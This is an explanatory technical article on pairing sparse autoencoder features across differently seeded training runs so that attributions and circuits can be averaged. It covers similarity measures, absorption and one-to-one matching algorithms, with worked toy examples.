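# Matching features across sparse autoencoder training runs before aggregating interpretations

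## Why features from different training runs cannot be averaged directly

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to make that activity readable. At each layer, a language model holds a long vector of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its text. The individual coordinates are hard to interpret because each often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Many of those directions have a plain meaning. For example, one contributes when the text is about dogs, and another when it mentions a weekday. Researchers can then explain an output of the larger model by naming the directions that produced it.

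The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depend on its training run. If a researcher trains a second SAE on the same layer of the same model and changes only the random seed that sets the starting weights, the features appear in a different order and some of them are different. An explanation drawn from one SAE may therefore depend partly on its seed. The obvious remedy is to train several SAEs and average the results, but the average is meaningful only if it combines corresponding features, and finding which features correspond takes most of the effort.

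### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Write x for the vector that the model holds at one layer and one token. The SAE has an encoder matrix E with one row per feature, a decoder matrix D with one column per feature, and two offset vectors, e and b. The encoder first gives every feature a score, p = Ex + e, so that a feature scores high when x points along its encoder row. A selection rule then turns the scores into activations z, most of them zero. Finally the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its activation:

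x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The result x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Two common selection rules are ReLU, which keeps every positive score and sets the others to zero, and TopK, which keeps only the k largest positive scores. The public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, select 16 of their 32,768 features at each token (Li, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*).

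Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to minimise the squared distance between x and x̂ over millions of tokens or more, while the larger model stays fixed. With ReLU, the loss usually includes a second term, the sum of the activations times a constant λ, which keeps the activations sparse. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) point out in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* that TopK SAEs don't need this penalty, because the TopK rule itself caps the number of active features. Neither loss includes a term for what a feature means or which row it occupies.

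One training of one SAE, with its own seed, size and data order, is a run. A feature is one learned unit of one run: an encoder row, a decoder direction dⱼ (usually of length one) and an activation zⱼ on each input. The product zⱼdⱼ is the feature's contribution to the reconstruction, in the vocabulary of Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*. All the features of one run form its dictionary. What a feature stands for, "dogs" say, is a concept, and it needs a separate word because two runs can represent one concept with quite different units. (Suvorikova and colleagues, like many others, call the learned unit a latent and keep "feature" for the property behind it.)

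### Attributions and attribution graphs

An attribution is an estimate of how much one feature contributes to a chosen output, such as the model's score for "barks" as the next word. A simple method multiplies the feature's activation zⱼ by the slope of the output as x moves along the feature's decoder direction dⱼ. If the output is a linear function of x, subtracting zⱼdⱼ from x would lower the output by exactly this product. Real outputs are rarely linear in x, and for nonlinear outputs the product is a first-order approximation of that change.

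The target of an attribution can also be another feature. Suppose there are SAEs at two successive layers. Raising the activation of upstream feature i slightly moves the first layer's vector along dᵢ. The part of the model between the layers turns this into a movement of the second layer's vector, which changes the downstream encoder's scores. Li writes this chain as one matrix, W = EJD, where D is the upstream decoder, E is the downstream encoder and J is the matrix of derivatives of the model's block between them. The entry in row j and column i is the rate at which downstream score j changes with upstream activation i.

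An attribution graph draws such effects as edges between features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) weight each edge by the activation of its source feature, and add nodes for the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the outputs. (They use transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a component's output from its input. The graph is constructed the same way with SAEs.) Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph. Their default settings cut the number of nodes tenfold and reduce the behaviour explained by a fifth. A circuit is the part of the graph that a researcher keeps as the explanation.

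The results of each run are indexed by feature number. For example, feature 4,012 adds 0.7 to the output, and feature 88 excites feature 19,530. The lazy way to average over runs is to average the results for features that have the same number.

### Feature numbers carry no meaning

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses a thought experiment to explain why direct averaging fails. If you shuffle the rows of a trained SAE's encoder and the columns of its decoder in the same way, every feature keeps its encoder row, decoder direction and activations, and only its index changes. If P is the permutation matrix, z the original activations and D the original decoder, the new activations are Pz and the new decoder is DPᵀ, so the reconstruction is still DPᵀPz = Dz. This holds for both ReLU and TopK, because ReLU acts on each score separately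 and TopK selects scores by size, regardless of position.

The shuffled SAE therefore has the same loss on every input, and nothing in training favours one order over another. The random starting weights determine whether the dog feature ends up in row 7 or row 30,000. Three features have six possible orders, while for 32,768 features the number of orders has more than 130,000 digits.

The scale of a feature's weights is also arbitrary, but this is easier to deal with. With ReLU, doubling a feature's encoder row and offset and halving its decoder direction leaves its contribution unchanged. Most training recipes remove this freedom by fixing the length of every decoder direction at one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats two dictionaries as equivalent when one is a reordered and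 rescaled copy of the other.

Attribution graphs have this problem in both dimensions of their weight matrix W. Reordering the upstream dictionary permutes the columns of W, and reordering the downstream dictionary permutes its rows. The entry in row 5, column 9 of one run's matrix is therefore no more related to the same entry in another run's matrix than to any other entry.

This ambiguity is harmless because it destroys no information. Given a shuffled copy of an SAE, one can recover the shuffle by looking for identical features, then realign every attribution. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026), a study of image models, uses a permuted and rescaled copy as a sanity check that any matching method should pass. If different seeds only shuffled the features, matching would just mean undoing the shuffle.

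The matching problem arises in full only when SAEs are initialised with different random seeds, so it is worth checking the seeds of public SAEs. The team behind Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialised every SAE in the collection with the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that earlier successes in aligning those SAEs across layers depended on that choice. Agreement between two SAEs that share an initialisation is weak evidence that SAEs from independent runs would agree.

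### Runs also learn different features

Paulo and Belrose corrected for the different order of features in each run by pairing features across runs to maximize their similarity. In some pairs, the two features were close counterparts, while in others they had little in common. Many of the features without a counterpart were quite interpretable, so they were not simply noise. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide across 96 runs on one layer of GPT-2. Many features appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The proportion of shared features depends heavily on the model, the selection rule and the dictionary size, and published figures range from about 30% to over 90%.

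Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between training runs to the loss having many local optima, so that different starting weights lead to different solutions. This cannot be the full explanation, because in some cases many dictionaries are all perfect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which every vector x lies on a single line, in the direction v. Two features lean away from v by the same angle, one towards a perpendicular direction u and the other towards −u. Added in equal amounts, they cancel along u and leave only v. With two mirror-image features for the negative half of the line, the SAE reconstructs every x with zero error. The construction works at any angle below 90 degrees, so there are infinitely many perfect dictionaries. It also works if u is replaced by a direction perpendicular to both u and v. When the angle is close to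 90 degrees, the features in one of these two dictionaries are almost at right angles to those in the other, and neither dictionary is better.

Data on a single line are a very special case. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from earlier work on sparse coding to show that, if the data are varied enough, two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary up to order and scale. Both SAEs must also reconstruct the data perfectly, and in each of them no two different sets of k activations can give the same sum. The theorem guarantees uniqueness with a particular set of samples, which has 940,800 members for a toy dictionary of 16 features with three active at a time. For the dictionaries people use, the set would be larger than any data set. Fewer samples can be enough, and in Song and colleagues' synthetic test at that toy size, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions almost exactly from 50,000.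 But real SAEs also don't reconstruct the data perfectly. They typically leave about a tenth of the layer's variance unexplained, so their dictionaries can still differ.

### Splitting and absorption

Two kinds of difference have names, and both matter for matching because they break the assumption that each feature has one counterpart.

Splitting occurs when one feature in one run corresponds to several narrower features in another. A small dictionary may have a single feature for words that start with L, while a larger one has separate features for capital L and lowercase l. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such a pair in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. They do not consider splitting much of a problem for interpretation, because both features are easy to recognise and together cover what the single feature would.

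Absorption is a worse problem, in which a general feature is inactive on some inputs where it should be active because a more specific feature carries its content there. Chanin and colleagues' main example, from the same SAE collection, is a feature that appears to detect words starting with S. It is active on many S-words but not on "short", where a second feature, specific to that word, is active instead. The second feature's direction contains a small "starts with S" component, about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the feature is active about five times as strongly, so it supplies roughly the same amount. When the researchers removed that component, the "short" feature lost its large effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate the main feature most strongly would not notice the gap.

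Absorption lowers the training loss whenever one concept implies another. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which a general concept occurs alone with probability p₁₀ and together with a specific one with probability p₁₁. If δ measures absorption from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), reconstruction is perfect at every δ, but the expected sum of activations, which the sparsity term penalizes, is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀, so it falls as δ rises. For example, a dictionary without absorption needs two active features to represent "short" and "starts with S", while a dictionary with absorption needs one. The proof covers ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, but they also observed absorption in TopK SAEs.

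Absorption is one way two good dictionaries can differ, and it is convenient for calculations, but it should not be treated as the cause of all disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training raised agreement between seeds, although earlier benchmarks associate longer training with more absorption. They also saw no absorption in their own SAEs, though the metric they used was designed for a different part of the model.

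### Why anyone pools runs

Different training runs usually produce dictionaries that reconstruct a layer about equally well. Li trained eight runs on Pythia-70M, and the share of variance they left unexplained at the first of two layers ranged from 0.1090 to 0.1094. In Li's study of ablations, five runs on a layer of the image model DINOv2 ranged from 0.104 to 0.105. Choosing the best run would therefore depend on differences in the third or fourth decimal place. Similar reconstruction also doesn't imply similar features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data. An SAE trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed the layer almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 29% of the first SAE's features had a strict match in the second.

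Statisticians call the collection of models whose performance lies within a small tolerance of the best the Rashomon set. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of this set. The same problem applies to sparse autoencoder dictionaries. If a circuit runs through a feature that appears in one run out of ten, the circuit may still describe something real in the model, but the seed determined which feature was used to explain it. Song and colleagues warn that when instability is severe, findings about steering, unlearning or removing bias may be artefacts of the seed.

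Pooling runs is appealing for two reasons. First, a result that holds over many runs is less likely to be an accident of one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting how stable features are, and notes that aggregating over seeds can improve robustness but requires more compute. Second, several runs find more features than one does. Gadgil and colleagues start from evidence that each SAE captures only a limited subset of the features available in a layer. Neither benefit guarantees that the pooled results are correct. For example, the sparsity penalty pushes every run towards absorption, so ten runs could agree on a feature and all miss the same cases where it should activate.

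Gadgil and colleagues average the reconstructions of several SAEs. This works without matching features because each reconstruction x̂ is a vector in the model's own space, where the coordinates mean the same thing in every run. Attributions can't be averaged this way because they are indexed by feature, and the same index can refer to different features in different runs.

### A small example

Three mutually perpendicular unit vectors can illustrate the problem: g represents "animal", s represents "dog" and m represents "Monday". A text about a cat gives x = g. A text about a dog gives x = g + s, because a dog is an animal, so s never occurs without g.

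Run A learns the three directions separately, as A1 = g, A2 = s and A3 = m. Each encoder row equals its feature's decoder direction, so on the dog text the activations are 1, 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is g + s.

In run B, the first feature is the Monday feature, B1 = m. B2 has the direction g and the encoder row g − s, which gives 1 on the cat text and 1 − 1 = 0 on the dog text, so B2 is an animal feature that does not activate on dogs. B3 has the direction (g + s)/√2 and the encoder row √2·s. Its activation is 0 on the cat text and √2 on the dog text, where it alone contributes √2 · (g + s)/√2 = g + s. This is complete absorption, as in Chanin and colleagues' proof, with the direction scaled to length one.

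Both runs reconstruct both texts perfectly. Suppose an output equals twice the g component of x plus its s component, which is 3 on the dog text. In run A, "animal" accounts for 2 of that and "dog" for 1. In run B, the slope of the output along B3 is (2 + 1)/√2. Multiplying this by the activation √2 gives 3, so B3 accounts for the whole output.

| Feature number | Run A: direction | Run A: attribution | Run B: direction | Run B: attribution | Average by number |
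|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g (animal) | 2 | m (Monday) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | s (dog) | 1 | g (animal), silent on dogs | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | m (Monday) | 0 | (g + s)/√2 (dog and animal) | 3 | 1.5 |

With run A's labels, "Monday" ranks first in the averaged explanation, even though the text never mentions Monday. Run B's labels are only a little better, because "Monday" gets 1, twice as much as "animal". The averages still add up to 3, the correct output, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

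Two different faults are at work in the table. One is the numbering, and moving B1 next to A3 cures it for "Monday". The other survives every reordering, because run B has no feature that does what A1 does on dog texts, and B3 lies at 45 degrees to both g and s. Getting from here to an average that someone could defend takes five steps:

1. Compare. Decide what makes two features alike. A2 and B3 are active on exactly the same texts and yet point in different directions, so the answer depends on whether one looks at activations or directions (or at effects on the output, or at written explanations).
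2. Pair. Compute which features correspond under that measure, allowing for a feature like B3 that covers the ground of two.
3. Test whether the paired features really do the same thing in the model, preferably on inputs that had no part in the pairing.
4. Interpret the remainder. A feature without a partner may be noise, a rare concept that the other runs missed, or a different way of dividing up the same content.
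5. Pool the attributions or circuits over the correspondence that survives, and report how many runs stand behind each number.

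## Choosing what to compare: directions, activations, effects or explanations

Whether A2 and B3 in the small example count as the same feature depends on whether we compare their directions in the weights, their activations on shared text, their effects on the model's output, or their written explanations. These comparisons can match one feature to different partners, and the computation required ranges from a single matrix product to millions of extra passes through the model.

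### Directions

For feature j of one run and feature k of another, with decoder directions of length one,

decoder cosine = dⱼ · dₖ

The cosine similarity between two feature directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and negative when they oppose each other. The directions are comparable because both runs reconstruct the same layer, so they lie in the same space. The calculation needs only the weights, and although two dictionaries of 32,768 features each have about a billion pairs, one matrix product gives all the cosines. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, preferred this method to correlating activations, which takes a lot of data.

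The encoder cosine applies the same idea to the encoder rows, divided by their lengths because training usually leaves those free:

encoder cosine = (Eⱼ · Eₖ) / (‖Eⱼ‖ ‖Eₖ‖)

A feature's decoder direction is what it adds when it is active, while its encoder row helps determine when it is active. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) paired features of a public Gemma SAE with those of an SAE trained on specialised text, once by decoder and once by encoder. Most features with a close partner by one measure also had one by the other, but a smaller group got different partners depending on the measure.

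Neither cosine determines the activations, which also depend on the encoder offset and, in a TopK SAE, on the scores of all the other features. Li showed that features with the same decoder direction can have different effects by copying trained SAEs and moving the encoder rows to other features while leaving every decoder direction in place. Each feature and its counterpart in the copy had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but for all 640 sampled pairs, removing one feature did not change the model's output in nearly the same way as removing the other. Between SAEs trained with different seeds, 12% to 70% of the pairs that Li matched by direction had matching effects, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

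### Activations

Write 𝔼[…] for the average over a shared set of tokens. Then

activation similarity = 𝔼[zⱼzₖ] / √(𝔼[zⱼ²] 𝔼[zₖ²])

Activations are never negative, so the result lies between 0 (never active together) and 1 (always active together, in a fixed proportion). To compute it, the text passes through the model once, up to the layer, and each run's autoencoder encodes the same vectors. If each run has 16 active features per token, a token adds to at most 256 of the billion sums. The amount of text matters more than the computation, because a feature that is active once in 100,000 tokens appears about ten times in a million, too few for a reliable estimate.

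The formula doesn't subtract the average activations, which inflates the similarity of features that are active very often. Suppose two unrelated features each have activation 1 on a share p of the tokens and 0 elsewhere. Both are active on a share p² of the tokens, so their similarity is p²/p = p. This is only 0.01 if p is 1%, but 0.8 if p is 80%. The Pearson correlation subtracts the averages and would be zero in both cases. In the smallest experiment of Suvorikova and colleagues, the best one-to-one pairing had an average activation similarity of 0.57, and the best pairing by Pearson correlation averaged 0.48.

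The match rate also depends on the text used to measure activations. In the same experiment, with the same SAEs, 30.9% of features had a partner with activation similarity of at least 0.7 on stories about animals, compared with 28.7% on stories about families. Reports of activation-based match rates therefore need to describe the text used.

Two runs may learn the same direction but have low activation similarity because their encoders are imprecise. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained SAEs on synthetic data with known directions and activations. In the easiest setting, a ReLU SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98, but its activations correlated with the true ones at only 0.83. Keeping the decoder and optimising the activations for each input raised the correlation to 0.975, so most of the error came from the encoder, which estimates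 activations in one step. If two runs disagree for this reason, optimising their activations before the comparison would remove some of the noise. But the attributions to be averaged usually come from the encoder's own activations, errors included, so the match should hold for those too.

### How far directions and activations can disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues use two small cases to prove that neither of these measures constrains the other, even when the reconstruction is exact.

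Two features can have the same decoder direction but activate on different inputs. For example, if every vector x points along one direction g and only its length varies, two features with direction g can reconstruct every x perfectly, with one active only when the length is at most 2 and the other only when it is greater. If two runs both learn this pair, the "short" feature of one run and the "long" feature of the other have decoder cosine 1 and activation similarity 0.

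**Perpendicular directions, same inputs.** Every x is a multiple of g₁ + g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. One feature has decoder direction g₁ and the other has g₂, and their activations are equal on every input. The reconstruction is again perfect, but the decoder cosine is now 0 and the activation similarity is 1.

An ordinary ReLU encoder could learn the second case but not the first, because a ReLU feature's activation can't grow with the length of x and then drop to zero. The definitions still allow the first case, and feature splitting can come close to it in practice, when a run has several narrow features with similar directions that are active on different words.

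A similarity threshold chosen for one measure cannot be carried over to another. The experiment with the animal and family stories used five SAEs with 64 features each, trained on a tiny language model. At a threshold of 0.7, about 1% of features had a match by decoder cosine and about 30% had one by activation similarity. A gap this large is probably not typical. A quarter of the features were active on every token, which raises activation similarity overall, and far more than 1% of features match by decoder cosine in dictionaries of ordinary size.

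### Effects on the output

Let F be the part of the model after the layer, up to whatever output is of interest. Removing feature j changes that output by

Δⱼ(x) = F(x − zⱼdⱼ) − F(x)

and the causal similarity is the cosine between two features' changes, taken over all the inputs together:

causal similarity = 𝔼[Δⱼ · Δₖ] / √(𝔼[‖Δⱼ‖²] 𝔼[‖Δₖ‖²])

Suvorikova and colleagues connect this to activation similarity through a first-order approximation. For a small change, Δⱼ is roughly −zⱼJdⱼ, where J (the Jacobian) is the matrix of derivatives of F at x. Suppose J is the same for every x. Then J and the directions can be taken outside the averages. The numerator becomes 𝔼[zⱼzₖ] times the dot product of Jdⱼ and Jdₖ, and the denominator becomes √(𝔼[zⱼ²] 𝔼[zₖ²]) times the lengths of Jdⱼ and Jdₖ. So

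causal similarity ≈ activation similarity × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

The second factor is the cosine between the directions after the rest of the model has acted on them. Its magnitude can't exceed 1, so activation similarity is an upper bound on the magnitude of causal similarity. Under these assumptions, if a pair has an activation similarity of 0.3, we can rule out a causal similarity of 0.7 without running the model further.

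The formula does not include the decoder cosine, because J can change the angles between directions. Suvorikova and colleagues construct two features, u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, whose decoder cosine is 0.98. If the output depends on v but not on u, these features push it in opposite directions. Perpendicular directions can also have identical effects, if the output depends only on the sum of the components along them.

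When the output is a single number, such as the score for one next word, Jdⱼ and Jdₖ are single numbers too, so their cosine is either +1 or −1 (unless one of them is zero). If J is also constant, causal similarity is activation similarity multiplied by that +1 or −1.

In a real language model, J is not constant because attention and the nonlinear units respond differently to different inputs, so J can't be taken outside the average and the upper bound fails. Suppose there are two equally common inputs and two features with the same direction. Both features have activation 1 on the first input, but on the second, one has activation 3 and the other has activation 0. Their activation similarity is 1/√10, or 0.32. If the output does not respond to that direction on the second input, only the first input counts, and the causal similarity is 1. Suvorikova and colleagues replace the bound with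 a weighted activation similarity, which weights each input by how strongly the output responds to the two directions there. This is correct for any J, but it requires the derivatives at every input, so it no longer provides a quick screen. Features that are never active together can still be ruled out without derivatives, because their first-order causal similarity is zero whatever J is.

The approximation can also fail because removing a feature is not a small change. The error in Δⱼ is at most zⱼ²/2 times the largest curvature of F anywhere on the path from x to x − zⱼdⱼ. For example, F(x) = x + 10x³ has slope 1 and no curvature at x = 0, but removing a contribution of size 1 there changes the output by −11, while the first-order estimate is −1.

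### Size matters when averaging

All the cosines above discard size, but an average of attributions depends on it. Li uses a measure that keeps it. Subtract what one feature adds at the layer from what the other adds, square the length, average over tokens, and divide by the average squared length of the first feature's contribution. Expanding the square gives

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the activation similarity, and r is the ratio of the second feature's root-mean-square activation to the first's. The error is near zero only if all three are near one. Li's tolerance is 0.25, and it is stricter than it may sound. A pair with r = 1 and c = ρ = 0.9 has an error of 0.38 and fails.

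We can compute all the measures for the two runs of the small example if we assume cat and dog texts are equally common and use the same output as before (twice the g component plus the s component).

| Pair | Decoder cosine | Encoder cosine | Activation similarity | Causal similarity | Layer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (animal), B2 (animal, silent on dogs) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
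| A1 (animal), B3 (dog and animal) | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| A2 (dog), B2 (animal, silent on dogs) | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A2 (dog), B3 (dog and animal) | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A1's best match is B2 by decoder cosine, but B2 and B3 tie by activation similarity. A2 and B3 match perfectly by encoder, activation and causal similarity, yet on the dog text A2 has an attribution of 1 and B3 an attribution of 3. Averaging these attributions gives 2, which is wrong for "dog" in run A and for "dog and animal" in run B. No pair in the table matches by layer error, which is correct here because absorption has left no single feature in run B that does what A1 or A2 does.

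### Directions as a guide to causes

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) tests whether decoder cosine can find causal relations. The experiment compares layers rather than seeds. The researchers trained TopK SAEs at three places in Pythia-160M: on the vector before a layer's feed-forward block takes effect (read from the end of the previous layer), on the update that this block adds, and on the vector at the end of the layer. They searched for triples in which an earlier feature and an update feature jointly predict a later one, and checked each triple by removing the update feature's contribution.

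In 38,125 of 262,735 triples, the removal changed the later feature by at least two of its own standard deviations. In 88.0% of those strong cases, neither the earlier feature nor the update feature had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the later one. With a threshold of 0.4, the proportion was still 62.1%. The cosine therefore missed most of the strong effects, although a high value was informative. Of the triples with an update feature above 0.7, 70.2% had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples. In a partial check on the larger Gemma-3-4B, which covered only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, a smaller share of the strong cases (53.6%) fell below 0.7 on both cosines.

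These percentages concern circuits, which connect features in different layers, and are not error rates for matching features across seeds. A feature doesn't have to resemble the later features it affects, and a layer that computes something new ought to produce features with new directions. Two runs at the same layer, however, are supposed to yield similar features. Once features have been paired within each layer, the edges between layers still have to come from measured effects, because similar directions would reveal only a minority of them.

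### Explanations

One can also compare the features' explanations instead of their vectors. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) does this to grade matches between layers. A language model writes a caption for each feature from the tokens that activate it. The same model then rates each pair of captions "similar", "maybe" or "different", for 3, 2 or 1 points, and the explanation agreement is the average score. The ratings fluctuated, so Cao and colleagues repeated each evaluation five times. They used 100 pairs per comparison and did not have the language model search for matches, because searching all pairs would take too much computation. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features each would need about a billion judgements.

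Explanations are a coarse basis for matching features, although they are what a reader of the pooled result will see. Cao and colleagues looked at features that are active at the equals sign of sums such as "5+3=". One feature may be active whenever the first number is 5, and another for a different set of sums. "Addition" is a fair caption for both, but averaging their attributions would mix two different steps of the calculation. Volunteers compared the features' activation patterns without knowing which method had proposed each match, and ranked Cao and colleagues' method well above other methods. This method represents each feature by the model's internal states where that feature is most active, then measures the distance between two features' sets of states. Two features can therefore match if they are active in similar contexts, even if they are active on different tokens.

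A good explanation is also no evidence that the feature matters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings the automatic interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues did the same with GPT-2. Explanations of the random model's SAE features could still score highly, but most of those features did not reappear with a new seed. Matching by explanation could still pair such features across runs, because the features in both runs can have plausible explanations.

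Explanations are more useful after matching. If two features agree in direction and activation but their explanations differ, either the explanations are unreliable or the features differ in a way the measurements did not cover. A person can inspect the pair to find out which.

### Which measure for which claim

A list of concepts that recur across runs is the least demanding result. Decoder cosine similarity takes almost no compute and shows whether the directions recur. But a concept also implies when a feature is active, so the list should be checked by comparing activations on shared text, which requires one partial pass through the model. Captions can then provide one name for each group of matched features.

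Averaging attributions has a stricter requirement, because the paired features must have similar attributions on each input. An attribution is, apart from its sign, the first-order effect of removing a feature. For a single-number output, the first-order causal similarity is therefore the cosine between two features' attributions across inputs, and the relative squared difference between those attributions adds the check on size. This takes little compute because the slope of the output at x is a property of the model, so one backward pass per text is enough for every feature of every run. The matching should use different texts from those whose attributions will be averaged, because using the same texts would select for the agreement that the average then shows.

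A causal circuit describes what happens when features are removed, so matching features for one requires the exact Δⱼ. Computing it on 500 inputs for each of 32,768 features takes about 16 million passes through the later layers per run. This isn't necessary for every candidate pair, because direction and activation can reduce the candidates to a short list, and the layer error can shorten it further. In Li's image models, a cutoff on the layer error correctly predicted, for more than 98% of pairs, whether removing each feature would have a similar effect on the output. For a circuit across two layers, it is convenient to compare effects on the model's own vector at the second layer, because the upstream features can then be matched without first matching the downstream ones.

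## Pairing features one to one across two or more runs

A similarity measure gives a number for every pair of features from two runs. Averaging attributions also requires a rule that uses those numbers to choose which pairs to match. Most published work applies such rules to decoder cosines, as do the examples in this section, but the rules work equally well on activation or causal similarity.

### From two dictionaries to a list of pairs

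1. Normalise. Divide every decoder direction (and every encoder row, if needed) by its length.
2. Drop dead features, meaning those that are never active. They contribute to no attribution, and their directions are mostly left over from the random starting weights. One way to find them is to count activations on a few million tokens. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a shortcut that needs only the weights, and keeps a feature if its encoder row and decoder direction have a cosine above 0.1.
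3. Compute the similarity matrix, with a row for each feature of one run and a column for each feature of the other.
4. Pair the features by one of the rules below.
5. Apply a threshold and discard the pairs that fall short. Features left without a partner are unmatched.

The cosines in step 3 should keep their signs. SAE activations are never negative, so a feature with direction −d can only subtract what a feature with direction d adds, and the two are not interchangeable. Song and colleagues use absolute values because, in sparse coding theory, a direction and its opposite are equivalent.

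Suppose run P and run Q have three features each, with these cosines:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| P2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| P3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Nearest-neighbour matching matches each feature in P to the most similar feature in Q. P1 and P2 both match to Q1, P3 matches to Q3, and nothing matches to Q2. Searching from Q to P would give a different result, because Q1 and Q2 would both match to P1.

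Mutual nearest-neighbour matching keeps a pair only if each feature is the other's nearest neighbour. That leaves P1–Q1 and P3–Q3. P2 and Q2 stay unmatched, although each has a candidate with a cosine of at least 0.8.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the complete one-to-one matching with the largest total similarity. Pairing P1–Q1, P2–Q2 and P3–Q3 gives 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.95 = 2.15. Pairing P1–Q2, P2–Q1 and P3–Q3 gives 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.95 = 2.60, which is the highest of the six possible totals. The algorithm pairs P1 with its second-best candidate because this lowers P1's similarity by only 0.10 and raises P2's by 0.55.

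With a threshold of 0.7, the match rate is 100% by the Hungarian algorithm and 67% by mutual nearest neighbours. It isn't obvious which rate is right. P1 and Q1 resemble each other more than they resemble any other feature, and the Hungarian algorithm pairs them with other features only because doing so raises the total similarity. If P1 and P2 are both parts of Q1, no one-to-one rule can match them correctly.

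*CHORUS* (2026), a study of decoding what people see from their brain activity, tried both rules at a stage of its method where the correct pairs were known. The Hungarian algorithm returned 200 pairs, 73% of them correct, while mutual nearest neighbours returned about 134, of which 78% were correct. The mutual rule thus found over a quarter fewer correct pairs for a modest gain in precision, and the final decoding was worse. When averaging attributions, however, a wrong pair puts a wrong number into the average, while a missing pair only reduces coverage, so I would not assume that the larger set of pairs is better.

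For SAE runs of equal size, the choice between nearest-neighbour matching and the Hungarian algorithm seems to matter little. Paulo and Belrose found that both methods matched essentially the same share of features. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of features that the two methods matched and found an overlap of 0.978 (features in both sets divided by features in either).

The order of steps 4 and 5 can matter. For example, two runs with two features each might have cosines of 0.75 and 0.60 in the first row and 0.65 and 0.10 in the second. The Hungarian algorithm selects the pairs with cosines of 0.60 and 0.65, because their sum of 1.25 is higher than 0.75 + 0.10 = 0.85. A threshold of 0.7 then removes both pairs, and the match at 0.75 is lost. Setting all cosines below the threshold to zero before pairing avoids this.

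### Time and memory at 100,000 features

Comparing every pair of features across two dictionaries of 100,000 features each gives ten billion cosines, which take up 40 GB at four bytes each. Computing them takes seconds on a modern graphics processor. A program can do nearest-neighbour and mutual matching without storing the whole matrix by computing 1,000 rows at a time (0.4 GB) and keeping only the best entry so far for each row and column.

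Standard implementations of the Hungarian algorithm need the whole matrix, and their running time grows with the cube of the number of features. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and Belrose's study, reported in a blog post that matching 131,000 features with SciPy's implementation took 8 hours and more than 300 GB of memory. By extrapolation, matching 100,000 features would take about three and a half hours and 175 GB. That may be optimistic, since Song and colleagues needed a few hours for 65,536.

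Zeroing the cosines below the threshold also helps here. Most rows then have only a few nonzero entries, and the features usually fall into many small groups with no links between them. The Hungarian algorithm can solve each group separately and still reach the highest possible total similarity.

### Paulo and Belrose's strict match

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for every SAE and varied only the random starting weights. For each pair of SAEs, they ran the Hungarian algorithm once on decoder cosines and once on encoder cosines. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same feature and both cosines were at least 0.7.

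By this definition, two runs shared 42% of their features. (This published figure supersedes the 53% in the earlier EleutherAI post.) For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 30%.

The two matchings can be used to check each other. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 for features given the same partner by both matchings and 0.33 for the rest. EleutherAI chose the threshold of 0.7 because it excluded over 99% of the features on which the matchings disagreed.

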